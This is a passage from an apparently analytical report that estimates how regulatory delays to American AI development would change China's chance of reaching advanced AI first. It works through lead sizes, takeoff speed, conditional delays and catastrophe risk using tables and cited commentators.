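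| Fast, models decide | Unlikely to matter: the order rarely changes, but the loss could be permanent if it does | Serious: China's chance of coming first more than doubles with a two-month delay | Probably disastrous, unless the delay slows China too |
| Fast, deployment decides | Negligible: factories and robots take much longer than this to build | Mixed: a late model matters within weeks in hacking, but much less in manufacturing | Severe: China would have better AI as well as more factories to use it in |

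In the two gradual rows, there is little reason to oppose a rule that delays a model by a few days. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander compares the gain from avoiding such rules to improving GPT-7 to GPT-7.01 while China puts the equivalent of GPT-6 to work in factories and drones. If Klaassen and McDonald are right that China may already be years ahead in deployment, the US has no lead there for a delay to erase, though a delay could make catching up harder.

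Krishnan belongs mostly in these rows too. He writes on Strange Loop Canon that he doesn't put much weight on recursive self-improvement, at least without human intervention and time to adjust. His warning that every month matters applies to a future he considers fairly unlikely, so his objection to rules that burden AI users is more relevant to what he expects.

Of the four combinations, a fast takeoff with an outcome decided by deployment is probably the least likely. As Alexander points out, China's lead in humanoid robots and drones would look much less impressive if American models reached superintelligence while Chinese models were still approaching it. A large enough lead in models could make up for a shortage of factories. But that lead would have to last long enough for the US to build things, and a few months might not be enough.

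If takeoff is fast and models determine who wins, the timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because two countries in a tight race would both be tempted to abandon caution. If the US gives up a month of its lead early, it can't use that month to be careful later, when its models are more dangerous. This is a good argument for saving most of the lead until takeoff begins, but a weak one against using six days of it for tests and reports.

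### Which assumptions matter most

To compare the assumptions, start with the two-month delay that gives China a 15.9 percent chance, and change one thing at a time.

| Assumption | Values tried | Chance that China is first |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the US delay | 6 days to a year | 7% to 93% |
| Average lead | 12 months down to 1 month | 0.6% to 60% |
| Uncertainty about the lead (standard deviation) | 2 to 8 months | 2% to 31% |
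| China's reaction | From two-thirds of the delay passing on to China, to China speeding up by a month | 9% to 23% |

The length of the delay matters most. Arguing about "safety rules" in general isn't useful, because a reporting law and a strict cap on research compute are at opposite ends of the first row. Raising the cost of compliance from 1 to 2 percent has little effect, lengthening the delay from about three days to six and raising China's chance from 7.0 to 7.4 percent. For Krishnan's friction to have the effect of a two-month delay, the current laws would have to cost ten times Alexander's 2 percent.

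The average lead comes next in the table, but its rank depends on which leads are plausible. Twelve months is the low end of the lead Anthropic thinks the US could have by 2028 if it stopped distillation and the evasion of chip controls. One month is roughly what Kimi K3's most enthusiastic admirers thought the lead was in July 2026. If the average lead is between five and eleven months, which most of the evidence supports, the range of answers narrows to between 1 and 23 percent, and uncertainty about the lead matters slightly more than its average.

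China's reaction ranks last in the table only because the delay is short. For a delay of a year, which is what Larsen and Dean expect from a 15 percent research compute cap, China's chance of winning is 93 percent if none of the delay passes on to China and 31 percent if two-thirds of it does. Supporters of such a cap therefore need a good estimate of how much China depends on American progress, which matters little to the case for the 2025 state laws.

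Takeoff speed and the importance of deployment are missing from the table because they mostly affect how much a country loses by coming second. Krishnan suggests asking first how much is at stake in winning or losing. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that coming first decides the whole contest. A two-month delay, which adds nine percentage points to China's chance of coming first, would then make the US lose the contest in about eight cases out of 100. If the chance is only one in ten, the delay would make the US lose in about one case out of 100.

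That is a ninefold difference, so the value of coming first probably ranks second, after the length of the delay and ahead of the lead. This value depends largely on takeoff speed. A fast takeoff makes coming first more valuable and also lengthens the delay from a waiting period. People who expect a fast takeoff therefore have two reasons to think a waiting period would hurt the US in the race, though they usually also have the most reason to want one.

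### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes the US would continue the delay whatever China did. The AI Futures Project argues that the US could speed up again if China was about to become dominant. That option is very valuable, even if the US can measure its lead only roughly.

Suppose the government imposes the two-month delay only if it estimates the lead at more than four months, and its estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of two months. It would still impose the delay about two-thirds of the time, but China's chance of coming first would be 7.4 percent instead of 15.9 percent, no higher than with an unconditional delay of six days. If the errors were twice as large, China's chance would be 8.9 percent. A law that lets an agency suspend a waiting period or loosen a cap is therefore much less likely to let China win than one that Congress must vote to change.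 But the agency would have to know about secret Chinese models and act before the lead was gone.

The US lead can also change during and after the slowdown. If Parrack is right that more compute makes American research 1.9 times as fast as China's, the US would regain two lost months in a little over two months. If the slowdown ended a year before the decisive moment, the US might have regained all the lost time by then.

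Gan describes a change in the other direction. If both countries keep buying chips during a pause, the gap in ability can stay the same while the time needed to close it shrinks. In the example with a six-month lag, a country that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch up, while one that broke it after two years would need only 5.7 months. The US might believe it still had a year to react when it had less than six months.

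A disaster could stop American development for longer than any of the rules would. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an accident so alarming that the government halts the American companies for six months while China continues. Without any rule, that risk raises China's chance of coming first from 6.7 to 11 percent. If a rule delays the American companies by six days but halves the risk of the accident, as Alexander supposes light rules might, China's chance falls to 9.6 percent despite the delay.

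A two-month delay is harder to justify in this way. If it also halved the risk of the accident, China's chance of winning would be 18.5 percent. The delay would lower China's chance only if it prevented a halt that was otherwise more than 20 percent likely.

None of this includes the harm from the disaster itself, which could be far worse than coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes that harm in a game in which two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A country's chance of winning depends on the gap in capability and on how uncertain the technology is. The winner's advantage is a separate variable that ranges from zero to winner-takes-all. In the game, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for both countries, based on surveys of experts.

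In this game, if winning brings a smaller advantage, a less severe catastrophe is enough to make pausing in a country's own interest. The pressure to race is greatest when the two countries are almost level. When one country is clearly ahead, it may pause because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the other keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. This is close to what critics of a US slowdown fear. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but racing can still be the rational choice in the game.

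The same comparison works with this report's numbers. A two-month delay adds about nine percentage points to the chance that the US comes second. If a catastrophe would be as bad as coming second, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by nine points, which is more than half of a 15 percent risk. If a catastrophe would be five times as bad, a reduction of two points is enough. A six-day delay would need reductions of 0.7 and 0.14 points in the same two cases.

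A slowdown in one country might not lower the risk for the world, though. In Gan's simulations, if the follower keeps racing, a waiting period makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes a catastrophe somewhere in the world more likely. The waiting period slows the leader mostly at the end of takeoff, which lets the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. Gan assumes the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader, so this result depends partly on how careful Chinese companies turn out to be.
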